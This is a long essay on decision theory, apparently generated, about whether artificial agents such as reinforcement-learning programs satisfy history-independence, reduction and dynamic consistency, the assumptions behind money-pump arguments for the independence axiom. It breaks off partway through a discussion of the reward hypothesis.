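# Do artificial agents satisfy the assumptions behind dynamic-choice arguments for the independence axiom?

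## The argument from multi-step choice to the independence axiom

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. The theory rests on a few axioms about preferences, and much of the controversy concerns the independence axiom. Some arguments for this axiom involve decisions with several steps. According to these arguments, an agent whose preferences violate independence will make a plan and then drop it, or pay for something it could have had for free.

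Economists and philosophers developed these dynamic-choice arguments mostly with people in mind, but the arguments apply to any agent that meets their assumptions. The agent must ignore its past when it evaluates a decision, and it must treat a lottery played in stages like the equivalent lottery played all at once. Some versions also require it to foresee its own later choices. Whether people do these things is a question for psychology. An artificial agent is a program that selects actions, so anyone with its algorithm can often check whether it does them.

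### Lotteries, expected utility and independence

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An 80% chance of $4,000, with nothing otherwise, is a lottery, and so, as a limiting case, is $3,000 for sure. An agent that maximises expected utility gives each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

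Utility need not be proportional to money. The 80% chance of $4,000 pays $3,200 on average, but an agent that places little value on the fourth thousand dollars can take the sure $3,000 and still maximise expected utility.

The independence axiom concerns mixtures. If an agent prefers A to B, then mixing each with the same third lottery C, in the same proportion, leaves the preference unchanged. In symbols, with ≻ for "ranks above" and any probability p above 0 and below 1:

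if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C

Here pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, motivates the axiom with a coin toss that decides between two holidays. Adding travel money to one holiday makes that holiday better and changes nothing else, so it should make the whole prospect better. Given three further axioms (the agent can compare any two lotteries, its rankings are transitive, and no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another), independence yields the expected-utility formula. Independence is the axiom that makes the formula linear in the probabilities, so that cutting an outcome's probability to a quarter cuts its contribution to expected utility to a quarter.

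People do not reliably choose as the axiom requires. Offered $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000, many take the sure sum. When both chances of winning are cut to a quarter of their original size, leaving a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, many choose the gamble on $4,000. Each choice alone is consistent with maximizing expected utility, but no utility function allows both. If u($0) = 0, the first choice requires u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000). The second requires 0.25 × u($3,000) < 0.20 × u($4,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives u($3,000) < 0.8 × u($4,000), which contradicts the first. In the notation of the axiom, A is the sure $3,000, B is the 80% chance of $4,000, C is $0, and p is a quarter.

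Economists call this the common ratio effect, because the two chances of winning have the same ratio in both pairs. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, works through a version with prizes of $2,400 and $2,500 that goes back to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 experiments. Theorists have proposed many replacements for expected utility that allow the effect. The models already numbered "well into double figures" by 2000, according to Starmer's *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*.

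In a simplified member of one such family, rank-dependent utility, an agent values a single prize by multiplying the money by a decision weight instead of the probability. Suppose its weight is 1 for certainty, 0.70 for an 80% chance, 0.29 for 25%, and 0.26 for 20%. These weights are invented, but they follow a typical pattern in which small chances get more weight than their probability and large ones get less. The agent then prefers the sure $3,000 to the 80% chance of $4,000, by 3,000 to 2,800, and the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000, by 1,040 to 870.

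### The same chances in two stages

The second pair can also arise in stages:

```
start ──75%──> nothing
   │
   └───25%──> choice ──> $3,000 for sure
                  │
                  └────> 80% chance of $4,000, otherwise nothing
```

The agent has a 75% chance of getting nothing, in which case the problem ends, and a 25% chance of reaching a choice node. At that node it chooses between the same options as in the first pair, the sure $3,000 and the 80% gamble.

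At the start, the agent plans what it will do if it reaches the node. Planning to take the sure sum gives it a 25% chance of $3,000. Planning to take the gamble gives it a 25% chance of an 80% chance of $4,000, or a 20% chance overall. Each plan is a compound lottery, a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries. Under an assumption called reduction, the agent is indifferent between a compound lottery and the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. If reduction holds, choosing a plan is equivalent to choosing from the second pair, so the agent plans to take the gamble.

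If the 25% event happens, the agent reaches the decision node and the 75% branch is no longer possible. It now chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. If it evaluates only what can still happen, this is the same as being offered the first pair on its own, so it takes the $3,000. The assumption that an agent at a decision node ignores what has happened and what might have happened is called history-independence. Economists usually call it consequentialism (unrelated to the ethical doctrine) and philosophers separability. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, describe it as independence from "history and of unreachable eventualities", so it covers both the agent's past and the branches it did not take.

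The agent planned to take the gamble but took the sum instead. This violates dynamic consistency, which requires that an agent reaching a later node prefer to follow its best plan there. No new information prompted the change, since the agent knew from the beginning that it might reach this node and what it would find there.

More generally, history-independence, reduction and dynamic consistency together imply independence. To prove this, suppose an agent prefers A to B and faces a tree where it reaches a choice between A and B with probability p and gets C otherwise.

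1. By history-independence the agent prefers A at the node, as it would in a fresh choice.
2. By dynamic consistency its best plan at the start must already have been to take A. Had the best plan been to take B, the agent would now prefer B.
3. By reduction the plan to take A is worth the same to it as the one-stage lottery pA + (1 − p)C, and the plan to take B the same as pB + (1 − p)C.

Hence the agent prefers the first mixture to the second for any A, B, C and p, which is the independence axiom. An agent that violates independence must therefore fail at least one of the three conditions, though the result does not determine which.

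Howard Raiffa gave an early version in 1968, which Lotito retells. A ball comes out of an urn at nine o'clock, and if it is white, the agent will choose between two options. Raiffa asks whether the choice depends on what the prize would have been for an orange ball, and whether the agent would announce a different choice at 8:55, before the draw, from the one it makes at 9:05. Someone who answers no to both has accepted history-independence and dynamic consistency, and cannot go on choosing as people do in the $3,000 example without treating staged and unstaged lotteries differently. Peter Hammond formalized the argument in 1988, deriving both independence and the ordering of preferences from the principle that only the consequences of acts matter. Short statements of Hammond's theorem often leave out reduction. The essay *On The Independence Axiom*, posted on the LessWrong forum, gives the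 theorem as "Dynamic consistency + Consequentialism → Independence", which is correct only if the agent also treats staged and unstaged lotteries alike.

### What a violator stands to lose

An inconsistency between plan and action is not in itself a harm, so the pragmatic version of the argument tries to show that it leads to one. What harm it can show depends on whether the agent has foresight, meaning that it correctly predicts its later choices when it evaluates a choice now. The formal result does not assume foresight, which matters only for determining what harm the inconsistency causes.

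An agent that violates the independence axiom may prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose it holds a ticket that pays $3,000 if an event with a 25% chance occurs. For a dollar, someone offers to replace the ticket with one that gives an 80% chance of $4,000 if the same event occurs. The agent expects to keep the new ticket, which gives it a 20% chance of $4,000 overall, so it pays. If the event does not occur, the agent gets nothing and has lost a dollar. If the event does occur, the agent prefers the sure $3,000 and pays a second dollar to change back. Either way, it ends up one or two dollars worse off than if it had refused to trade. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a scheme of this kind, which philosophers call a money pump.

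An agent with foresight avoids that pump. It predicts that it will want to change back, sees that paying the first dollar would gain it nothing, and keeps its ticket. But another pump exploits this foresight, so the essay concludes too quickly that such agents are immune to money pumps. In the version in *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), the agent starts with the prospect it likes best, here the 20% chance of $4,000. It may first pay a small fee, which it owes whatever happens, to make the gamble final. If it refuses and the 25% event occurs, it gets an offer to swap the gamble for the sure $3,000. Reasoning backwards, it sees that it would accept the swap, so refusing the fee amounts to taking a 25% chance of $3,000. It likes that less than the gamble minus the fee, so it pays. It could have kept the same gamble for free by refusing both the fee and the swap.

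The agent with the weights given earlier values the gamble at $1,040 and the prospect it expects to end up with at $870, so it will pay up to $170 to bind itself.

This version of the argument is strong for two reasons. First, paying the fee ends the decision problem, so the agent doesn't need to believe that it would go on choosing sensibly after a mistake, which is a controversial assumption in arguments of this kind. Second, the $3,000 example violates even the weakest form of independence that Gustafsson considers, which rules out only an outright reversal (preferring A to B, but the mixture with B to the mixture with A). The stronger forms, including the one that expected utility theory needs, also forbid an agent that prefers A to B from being indifferent between the mixtures. Money-pump arguments for these stronger forms also require completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle,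 so ruling out the $3,000 pattern is not enough to establish expected utility theory.

In the most recent work in this line, *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) try to assume as little as possible. They study agents that care whether they know the odds, and so might prefer a bet on an urn with a known mix of balls to a bet on one with an unknown mix. They show that under modest assumptions such an agent must foresee a reversal in its preferences: it prefers X to Y now, but would like Y at least as much as X whether it learned that some event had occurred or that it had not. They then show that foreseeing such a reversal is enough for a money pump. The $3,000 tree fits their definition of a reversal. The agent initially prefers the plan to gamble, but it prefers the plan to take the sure sum if it learns that the 25% event has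 occurred, and the two plans are equally worthless if it learns that the event has not occurred.

Foresight also determines whether an agent with such preferences would have a reason to change them. An agent that wrongly expects to follow its plan has no such reason, because it believes it will get the gamble anyway. For an agent that predicts the switch, anything that makes its later self take the gamble is worth up to $170, and rewriting the preference it will act on at the node would work as well as a contract. But this only gives the agent a reason to change what it does at that node, in that tree. It could do that equally well by adopting a rule of keeping to its plans, while still violating independence. To conclude that it would turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser, one needs a further reason why that change is better than the alternatives, and the assumption that the agent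 can modify itself at all.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The different ways of handling the tree have names in the literature, and two of them go back to Robert Strotz's 1950s work on consumers who make spending plans and fail to keep them. Suppose that, before anything happens, the agent can pay $50 to commit itself to the gamble.

A naive chooser wrongly assumes that it will follow its plan. It plans on the gamble, declines to pay for a commitment it thinks it does not need, and takes the $3,000 if it reaches the node. (Lotito uses "myopic" for this. Gustafsson keeps that word for an agent that treats each choice as the only one it will ever make and so has no plan to abandon.)

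A sophisticated chooser predicts its deviations and plans around them. It knows that it would take the sure sum at the node, so it rules out the unbound gamble as a plan and pays the $50 to bind itself. Without an offer to bind itself, it expects to take the $3,000 and does so. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra modelled such a decision-maker as a team with one member at each node, each choosing the best reply to what later members will do.

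A resolute chooser carries out its original plan. It pays nothing, and if it reaches the node it takes the gamble, even though it would have taken the $3,000 if offered the same choice without any earlier stages.

### Three ways to keep the preferences

The formal result needs all its premises, so an agent can keep non-expected-utility preferences by failing to satisfy any one of them.

Mark Machina, in 1989, and Edward McClennen, in a book of 1990, gave up history-independence. Machina's objection is that history-independence brings back the very separability between branches that non-expected-utility agents reject. If an agent's attitude to the gamble depends on what else might have happened, there is no reason for the dependence to vanish once the die has fallen. A risk that the agent has run is, in a phrase of Machina's that Lotito quotes, "gone in the sense of having been consumed",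 and a person's dinner choice can sensibly depend on what they had for lunch. Formally, let V be the agent's ranking function for whole lotteries. At the node, Machina's agent does not compare V($3,000) with V(80% of $4,000). It puts the dead branch back in and compares

V(75%: nothing; 25%: $3,000) with V(75%: nothing; 25%: the gamble)

With the illustrative weights, the agent compares 870 with 1,040, as it did at the start, so it takes the gamble as planned. McClennen's agent behaves the same way through resolve, settling on a plan and treating it as governing its later choices. Lotito regards the two proposals as substantially equivalent. In practice, both require the agent to still have access, at the node, to facts about the chances it has already survived, or at least to the plan it made in light of them.

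In 1990, Uzi Segal proposed dropping reduction. The agent works backwards through the tree, replacing each lottery with the sure amount it considers equally good. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) calls this procedure folding back. For the agent with the illustrative weights, the gamble at the node is worth a sure $2,800. It values a 25% chance of $2,800 at $812 and a 25% chance of the sure $3,000 at $870, so it plans to take the $3,000, and does. Sarin and Wakker count Segal's model among those in which history-independence and dynamic consistency both hold everywhere. Yet the agent still violates independence, because it values a 20% chance of $4,000 in a single draw at $1,040, which is more than $870. The drawback of this solution is that the agent would pay up to $228 to have the same 20% chance of the same prize settled in one draw instead of two.

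Sarin and Wakker ask whether an agent can use the same family of models to value each stage and to value whole strategies in a single step. An agent that does this with rank-dependent utility can depart from expected utility in at most one stage. This restriction does not hold for every family. An agent that considers several probability assignments, and ranks options by their lowest expected utility across those assignments, can depart from expected utility at every stage, provided the set of assignments has the right structure.

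Sophisticated choice, finally, gives up consistency with the original plan. The agent reduces compound lotteries, ignores its history, and accepts that it would not carry out the plan it ranks highest. Authors classify it differently. Lotito, following McClennen, counts the sophisticated chooser as dynamically consistent because it rules out the plans it would not follow, then adopts one of the rest and carries it out. The agent is inconsistent if the standard is instead the plan it would most like to see carried out, and the binding fee exploits this inconsistency.

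| Agent | Expects to take at the node | Takes at the node | Pays $50 to commit to the gamble | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | the gamble | $3,000 | no | dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | $3,000, unless bound | $3,000, unless bound | yes | dynamic consistency |
| Resolute | the gamble | the gamble | no | history-independence |
| Folds back without reduction | $3,000 | $3,000 | no | reduction |

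On the plain tree, with no offer of commitment, the second and fourth agents behave identically, so watching them take the $3,000 will not reveal which assumption has failed. The offer distinguishes them, provided the committed gamble still plays out in two stages. The sophisticated chooser pays the fee, while the agent that folds back values the gamble at 812 before the fee and declines.

### The case for the assumptions

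Hammond's defence starts from the idea that an act's value depends only on its consequences. The agent's present act cannot lead to a branch that chance has closed off, so that branch should not affect the decision. The same idea supports reduction, since two plans that give the same outcomes the same chances have the same consequences. Gustafsson defends history-independence along similar lines and rejects resolute choice, arguing that it is irrational to act against one's own preference at the moment of choosing. Gustafsson gives reduction less attention, defining a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes and so ignoring the stages of a lottery from the start. This definition assumes reduction, which an argument against an agent like Segal's would need to establish.

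Other replies depend on how the decision problem is described. The textbook chapter *Risk* includes the agent's attitude to risk in the description of the outcomes, so that "nothing, after refusing a sure thing" differs from plain "nothing", and the apparent violation of independence disappears. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that dynamic consistency should apply only to the decision tree the agent itself has in mind.

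How people choose is a separate question from how they ought to choose. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested four principles of dynamic choice with real money, and only timing independence failed. This is roughly the principle that it makes no difference whether someone chooses before or after a chance event is resolved. It is close to dynamic consistency, so its failure suggests that the gap between plan and action occurs in practice as well as in theory.

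In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson saw no reason why consequentialism, in the sense of history-independence, should be less plausible for artificial agents than for other agents. That may well be right as a claim about rationality, but whether a particular program ignores its history is a separate, factual question that depends on what the program stores and what it computes at each step.

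## How to tell whether a program satisfies an assumption

History-independence, reduction and dynamic consistency are conditions on preferences. We could identify a program's preferences with its training objective, any value function it has learned, its policy, or its observable behavior. These can differ, so whether the program satisfies an assumption can depend on which one we choose.

### Objective, value function, policy and behaviour

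The training objective is the quantity that training is designed to increase, such as the average reward per episode (one complete run through a task). The value function is the program's learned estimate of what will follow from a state or an action. The policy is the rule that maps what the program observes or remembers to an action. Behaviour is what the program does when it runs, including any random choices and the effects of any surrounding software that blocks or changes its actions.

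The designer's objective, the program's learned values and its behaviour can all differ, as the two-stage $3,000 problem shows. Suppose a designer wants to maximise the rank-dependent value of the whole episode's payout, with the decision weights from the earlier example. The plan to gamble scores higher on that objective. But suppose the program learns a value function that applies the same weights only to what is still to come. At the choice node, the sure sum then has a higher value than the gamble, so a policy that picks the highest value takes the $3,000. If the program also acts at random one time in ten, as many learning programs do in order to explore, it takes the gamble on 5% of its visits to that node.

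The evidence differs from level to level. The objective is usually stated in the code or the paper, and mathematics can settle whether its ranking of complete policies obeys independence. But the objective only shows what training rewards, which may differ from what training produces. A tester can query a value function directly. Comparing its estimates for a two-stage lottery and the equivalent single draw gives evidence about reduction. Its estimates also give evidence about foresight, because any estimate for a first move depends on an assumption about later moves.

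A policy's inputs alone can sometimes show that it is history-independent. If it has no memory and receives only a description of the current node, it cannot respond to the path that led there. But a program that receives its whole history may still ignore it, so in that case the inputs don't settle the question. For a language model, behaviour is often the only evidence, because nobody can look up in its weights how much it values a gamble.

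Decision theorists mostly work at the level of behaviour. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson assume that preferences determine choices, so they discuss the preferences that choices reveal. They contrast this with Marciano Siniscalchi's treatment, in which dynamic consistency is a property of preferences and sophistication is a property of choices, so a sophisticated chooser can still be dynamically inconsistent. Either usage works for programs if we specify which level each claim is about. But a money pump exploits what an agent does, so when the levels differ, the agent's behaviour determines whether it is exploitable. The other three levels help to explain why.

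### One problem in four versions

A tester can check the assumptions by giving the agent the same problem in four versions.

1. In the fresh version, the agent chooses between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, with no earlier draw.
2. In the node version, the 75% risk comes first, and the agent makes that choice only if it survives.
3. In the commitment version, the agent picks one of the two options before the first draw and cannot change it afterwards. The draws still take place one after the other.
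4. In the one-stage version, the agent chooses between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, each settled by a single draw.

An agent violates history-independence if it answers differently in the fresh and node versions, dynamic consistency if it answers differently in the node and commitment versions, and reduction if it answers differently in the commitment and one-stage versions. Comparing the fresh and one-stage versions tests independence itself. Sarin and Wakker define dynamic consistency and history-independence by the same comparisons. They stress that committing in advance must not change the order or timing of events, which is why reduction needs its own comparison.

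Each version has only two possible answers, so if the fresh and one-stage answers differ, either one of the three assumptions has failed or all three have. If they agree, either none has failed or two have and their effects cancel. An agent can therefore look like an expected-utility maximiser in the two simplest versions and still violate history-independence and dynamic consistency.

The agents from the earlier example answer as follows:

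| Agent | Fresh | Node | Commitment | One-stage | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $3,000 | $3,000 | gamble | gamble | dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | $3,000 | $3,000 | gamble | gamble | dynamic consistency |
| Resolute | $3,000 | gamble | gamble | gamble | history-independence |
| Folds back without reduction | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | gamble | reduction |

Naive and sophisticated choosers give identical answers because they differ only in foresight. A tester can tell them apart by asking for a prediction before the first draw, or by charging for the commitment as before.

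### What the experiments on people contribute

The design comes from experiments on people, in particular a 1998 study by Cubitt and colleagues that found a failure of timing independence. *Dynamic Choice, Independence and Emotions*, by Hopfensitz and van Winden, reports that some people in that study committed to a choice before a draw that could leave them with nothing, others chose after surviving the draw, and the two groups chose differently. Hopfensitz and van Winden's own results, however, supported timing independence. They had 192 students divide €15 between a safe and a risky project, with a one-in-three risk of losing everything.

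In *Are bygones bygones?*, Cubitt and colleagues compared the fresh and node versions of a choice between £8 for sure and an 80% chance of £14. Of the 48 people who faced no earlier risk, 27 chose the gamble, as did 24 of the 50 who had survived a single 75% risk and 24 of the 46 who had survived six smaller risks with the same combined chance. The differences were far from significant, and only four of these 144 people mentioned the past when explaining their choice. More than half of all participants violated independence in the usual direction on a questionnaire, so the result was not due to a shortage of violators. However, groups of about fifty are too small to rule out a real difference of ten percentage points.

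The groups were small because each person could face only one version for money. If the experimenters had paid for several tasks, earlier winnings might have affected later choices. If they had paid for one task picked at random, every task would have become a branch of a larger decision tree, and predicting how people treat such a branch requires the kind of assumptions being tested. The node version needed especially many participants, because 233 of the 329 people who faced an earlier risk lost and never got to choose.

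Most of these difficulties do not arise with software. A tester can save a program together with its memory and load a separate copy for each version, so that no copy has been run on the other three. The tester can also repeat each version as often as needed, which makes it possible to test a program that chooses partly at random. With 10,000 runs per version, the margin of error on a difference between two frequencies is under 1.5 percentage points.

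Even with copying, a program that learns only from its own experience can't give a meaningful answer in the commitment version until it has trained on that version. The tester then has to train four copies separately, so the comparison tests the learning algorithm instead of one trained agent. Resetting a program also leaves its training in place, and a language model's training data may have included discussions of this problem. The tester also needs more than one set of numbers. *When Allais meets Ulysses*, an experiment in which each person faced several versions, found that the size of the probabilities had an important effect on violations of both reduction and dynamic consistency.

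The result of a test can also depend on whether it measures valuations or choices. In Hey and Paradiso's *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* (1999), students bid for the right to play a problem whose options came to a 30% chance of £4 or a 24% chance of £12. The average bid was £4.51 when they would choose after the first draw, £3.92 for the one-stage version, and £2.42 when they had to commit in advance. These differences don't by themselves show that the students violated dynamic consistency or reduction because, as Hey and Paradiso point out, someone can prefer one presentation of a problem and still choose the same option in all of them. The amounts also call for caution, since two of the three average bids exceed £2.88, the average payoff of the better option. Similarly, a program's value function can assign different values to two presentations of a problem while its policy chooses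 the same option in both.

### Writing the past into the state

A critic can object that history-independence is empty, because anyone can restore it by redescribing the problem. For example, the resolute chooser's state could include a flag that is set to 1 if the chooser has survived a 75% risk. The chooser would behave exactly as before, gambling if the flag is 1 and otherwise taking the money, but its policy would now depend only on the current state. The same redescription works for any agent, since a state can contain the entire history.

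Outcomes can be redescribed in the same way, as with the two kinds of "nothing" mentioned earlier. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, objects that a defender of expected utility can use such redescriptions to explain away any apparent counterexample. Faria also doubts that they assign properties to the right things. Certainty, for instance, is a property of a whole option rather than of any single outcome, because it depends on what happens in every possible case.

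The objection is stronger for programs than for people, because designers routinely choose what goes into a program's state. They add variables such as a running total of past rewards so that a policy can respond to them.

One reply is to fix the description before the test. The tester writes down the payoffs and treats two nodes as the same if they offer the same options, with the same chances of the same payoffs. Anything else the program stores counts as history, whatever the programmer calls it. The flag makes no difference to what can still happen, so the resolute chooser fails the test. In some problems, the verdict depends on how the tester describes the payoffs. An agent that responds to its running total is responding to its past if the payoffs are further payments, but if they are final totals, the running total is part of the payoffs themselves. In the $3,000 tree, nothing is paid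 before the node, so both descriptions give the same verdict.

Another reply allows redescription, but only by features that the agent has reason to care about. Faria discusses a proposal by the philosopher John Broome, on which two outcomes count as different only if something about them justifies preferring one to the other. Fairness plausibly justifies such a preference. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss Peter Diamond's example of a decision maker who can give an indivisible good to either of two equally deserving people, or toss a coin. Many would toss, because that gives both a chance. Once the coin has landed, someone who considered only what could still happen would face the original choice again, with the same reason to toss. But the earlier toss seems a good reason to stop. Bradley and Stefánsson think an agent may reasonably value chances for their own sake, but they leave open whether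 to include the chances in the description of the outcomes or to give up the axiom.

This reply does not cover every agent that violates independence. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) points out that an agent could conceivably care only about the money in outcomes and still have preferences that violate independence. A programmer can build one by making reward depend only on money and ranking whole lotteries with rank-dependent utility. The reward then does not justify the flag, and the resolute version of this agent counts as history-dependent under both replies. One could answer that the ranking of lotteries is itself among the agent's ends, a possibility the same work takes seriously. That may make the agent's choices rational, but they still depend on a closed branch.

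The two replies can give different results for language models, which aren't deployed with a list of the things they have reason to care about. For these models, fixing the description in advance is more workable because the tester doesn't have to decide which of the model's stated reasons are good.

### Nearly satisfying an assumption

To measure how large a violation is, and not only whether one occurs, the tester can vary the gamble's chance of winning in each version until the agent is indifferent. In the commitment and one-stage versions, the tester varies the chance of winning given that the 25% event occurs. An expected-utility maximiser has the same indifference point in all four versions.

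*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2026) applies a non-expected-utility model, with weights estimated from human choices, to these same lotteries. In the model, raising the 25% chance of $3,000 to 27% is enough to make the agent prefer it to the 20% chance of $4,000, as independence would require. By the model's formulas, the indifference point is about 94% in the fresh version and 79% in the one-stage version. A naive chooser with these preferences would show the entire 15-point gap between the node and commitment versions. More generally, if the indifference points in each neighbouring pair of versions differ by at most ε, those in the fresh and one-stage versions differ by at most 3ε, so an agent that nearly satisfies all three assumptions nearly satisfies independence in that problem.

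Chambers and Echenique prove what follows if the violations are small everywhere. For any lottery p, let u(p) be the chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, that the agent considers exactly as good as p. Their main condition is that, for all lotteries p and q and any mixing probability λ,

|u(λp + (1 − λ)q) − [λu(p) + (1 − λ)u(q)]| < ε

Given that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that it always prefers a higher chance of the best prize, there is then an expected-utility function ℓ that matches u on every sure prize and satisfies

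|u(p) − ℓ(p)| < (n − 1)ε

for every lottery p with n ≥ 2 possible prizes. In the example, the agent considers a 25% chance of $3,000 as good as a chance of just under 20% of $4,000, where expected utility would require a quarter of 94%, or about 23%. So ε is at least 0.036 for this agent. The guarantee weakens as prizes multiply: with ε at 0.04 and 26 prizes the bound reaches 1, the full width of the scale, and is worthless. Chambers and Echenique also prove a version that starts from approximate independence, with the weaker bound (d + 1)²ε when there are d + 1 prizes in all.

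They call their main condition approximate reduction of compound lotteries, which is easy to confuse with reduction in the four-version test. Their condition concerns mixtures that the agent already treats as one-stage lotteries, and with no error allowed it implies expected utility by itself. Reduction in the four-version test is much weaker. The naive chooser satisfies it perfectly, giving the same answer in the commitment and one-stage versions, but still violates independence. A near-perfect score on that comparison therefore doesn't show that an agent is close to maximising expected utility.

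Closeness also limits what an agent can lose in a single choice. If u and ℓ never differ by more than δ, the agent picks an option whose expected utility, measured by ℓ, is at most 2δ below the best available. This limit applies to each choice separately, so a program that makes the same small mistake thousands of times can lose a great deal in total.

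## Agents that maximise expected total reward: Q-learning and Sarsa

In reinforcement learning, programs learn from rewards by trial and error, and the standard objective is to maximise expected total reward. An agent that did this exactly would satisfy history-independence, reduction and dynamic consistency, and would correctly predict its own later choices. Programs that learn value estimates from experience can fail to do all this, most clearly when predicting their own later choices.

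### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the usual model in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The environment then produces a reward r and a new state s′ with probability p(s′, r | s, a). In a Markov decision process these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto see this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

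The return from step t onwards is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, the return is the total reward. If γ is smaller, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, which economists call exponential discounting.

Let v\*(s) be the highest average return that any policy can achieve from state s. Because each return is the next reward plus the discounted return after it, v\* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

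v\*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv\*(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states and rewards. The value of a state is what the best action yields on average, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. An agent that knows v\* and the probabilities can act optimally by looking one step ahead, since v\* already includes the later rewards.

The two-stage $3,000 problem is a small Markov decision process. With rewards in dollars and γ = 1, the choice node has a value of max(3,000, 0.8 × 4,000) = 3,200 and the start has a value of 0.25 × 3,200 = 800, so the agent gambles. The designer could instead make the reward the square root of the prize. At the choice node, the sure $3,000 would then have a value of 54.8 and the gamble 50.6, so the agent would take the $3,000.

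### Why an exact maximiser satisfies the assumptions

Suppose the agent has reached state s at step t. The return for the whole episode splits into two parts:

G₀ = (R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹Rₜ) + γᵗGₜ

The agent has already collected the rewards in brackets, so no later choice can change them. Since γᵗ is positive, the future actions that maximise the average of G₀ also maximise the average of Gₜ. By the Markov property, the average of Gₜ depends only on s and the agent's future actions. Past rewards and closed branches therefore don't affect which actions are best, so the agent's choice is history-independent.

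Adding history to the state, such as the flag for having survived a 75% risk, does not change this. The choice node would then have two entries in v\*, but they would be equal. An exact maximiser's choice could depend on the flag only when actions tie for the highest value.

Dynamic consistency follows from the same split. A plan's average return at the start is a weighted average over the nodes it might reach. If the plan were not the best available from one of those nodes onward, replacing that part would raise the overall average, so the original plan could not have been the best. Exponential discounting preserves this consistency because the passage of time multiplies all the remaining rewards by the same factor, without changing their ranking. Other discount schedules can reverse the ranking as time passes.

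Reduction holds because an average of averages is the overall average. The two-stage gamble and a single draw with a 20% chance of $4,000 are both worth 800. If γ = 0.9 and the second draw delays the prize by one step, discounting lowers the value of the two-stage gamble to 720, so a tester needs to make both versions pay on the same date.

Finally, the agent has foresight. The Bellman equation defines each action's value on the assumption that the agent will choose optimally afterwards, and an agent that acts on v\* will do so.

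The exact maximiser therefore gives the same answer in all four versions of the $3,000 problem, whatever rewards the designer attaches to the prizes.

### Independence as an input to the design

This agent satisfies independence because its designer chose to have it maximise expected total reward, which is linear in the probabilities. It did not come to satisfy independence by being exploited until it changed, or by foreseeing that it would be exploited. Several researchers have worked out exactly what else a designer commits to by expressing a goal as a sum of rewards.

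*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to derive expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. It applies them to lotteries over trajectories, which are complete records of the states an agent visits and the actions it takes. The axioms guarantee a utility for each trajectory, but they don't constrain how the utilities of different trajectories are related. For example, an agent might reach a junction by either of two roads and prefer to turn left if it came by one and right if it came by the other. Its preferences can satisfy all four axioms, but it has to remember which road it took to choose well.

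This example separates two parts of history-independence. If an agent maximises expected utility over trajectories, its choices may depend on what did happen but not on what might have happened, because branches it can no longer reach add the same fixed amount to the expected utility of every remaining plan. Independence is enough to rule out dependence on what might have happened, but ruling out dependence on the actual past requires a further axiom.

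Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call theirs memorylessness. For any trajectory τ ending in a state s, and any lotteries L and M over what follows from s,

τ followed by L ≿ τ followed by M if and only if L ≿ M

where ≿ means "ranks at least as high as". They prove that preferences satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness exactly when each transition x has a reward r(x) and a positive multiplier m(x) such that

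u(x followed by τ) = r(x) + m(x)u(τ)

Given such preferences and a Markov environment, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided the values of policies over endless trajectories exist. The multiplier makes this representation more general than an ordinary sum of rewards, because an event can make everything after it matter half or twice as much. To obtain the ordinary sum, in which every multiplier equals 1, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom that they call additivity.

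Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, cover the common cases with a single extra axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For every transition x there must be a number γ(x) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B over what follows, the agent is indifferent between these two mixtures:

- x followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(x)), and otherwise B
- x followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(x)), and otherwise A

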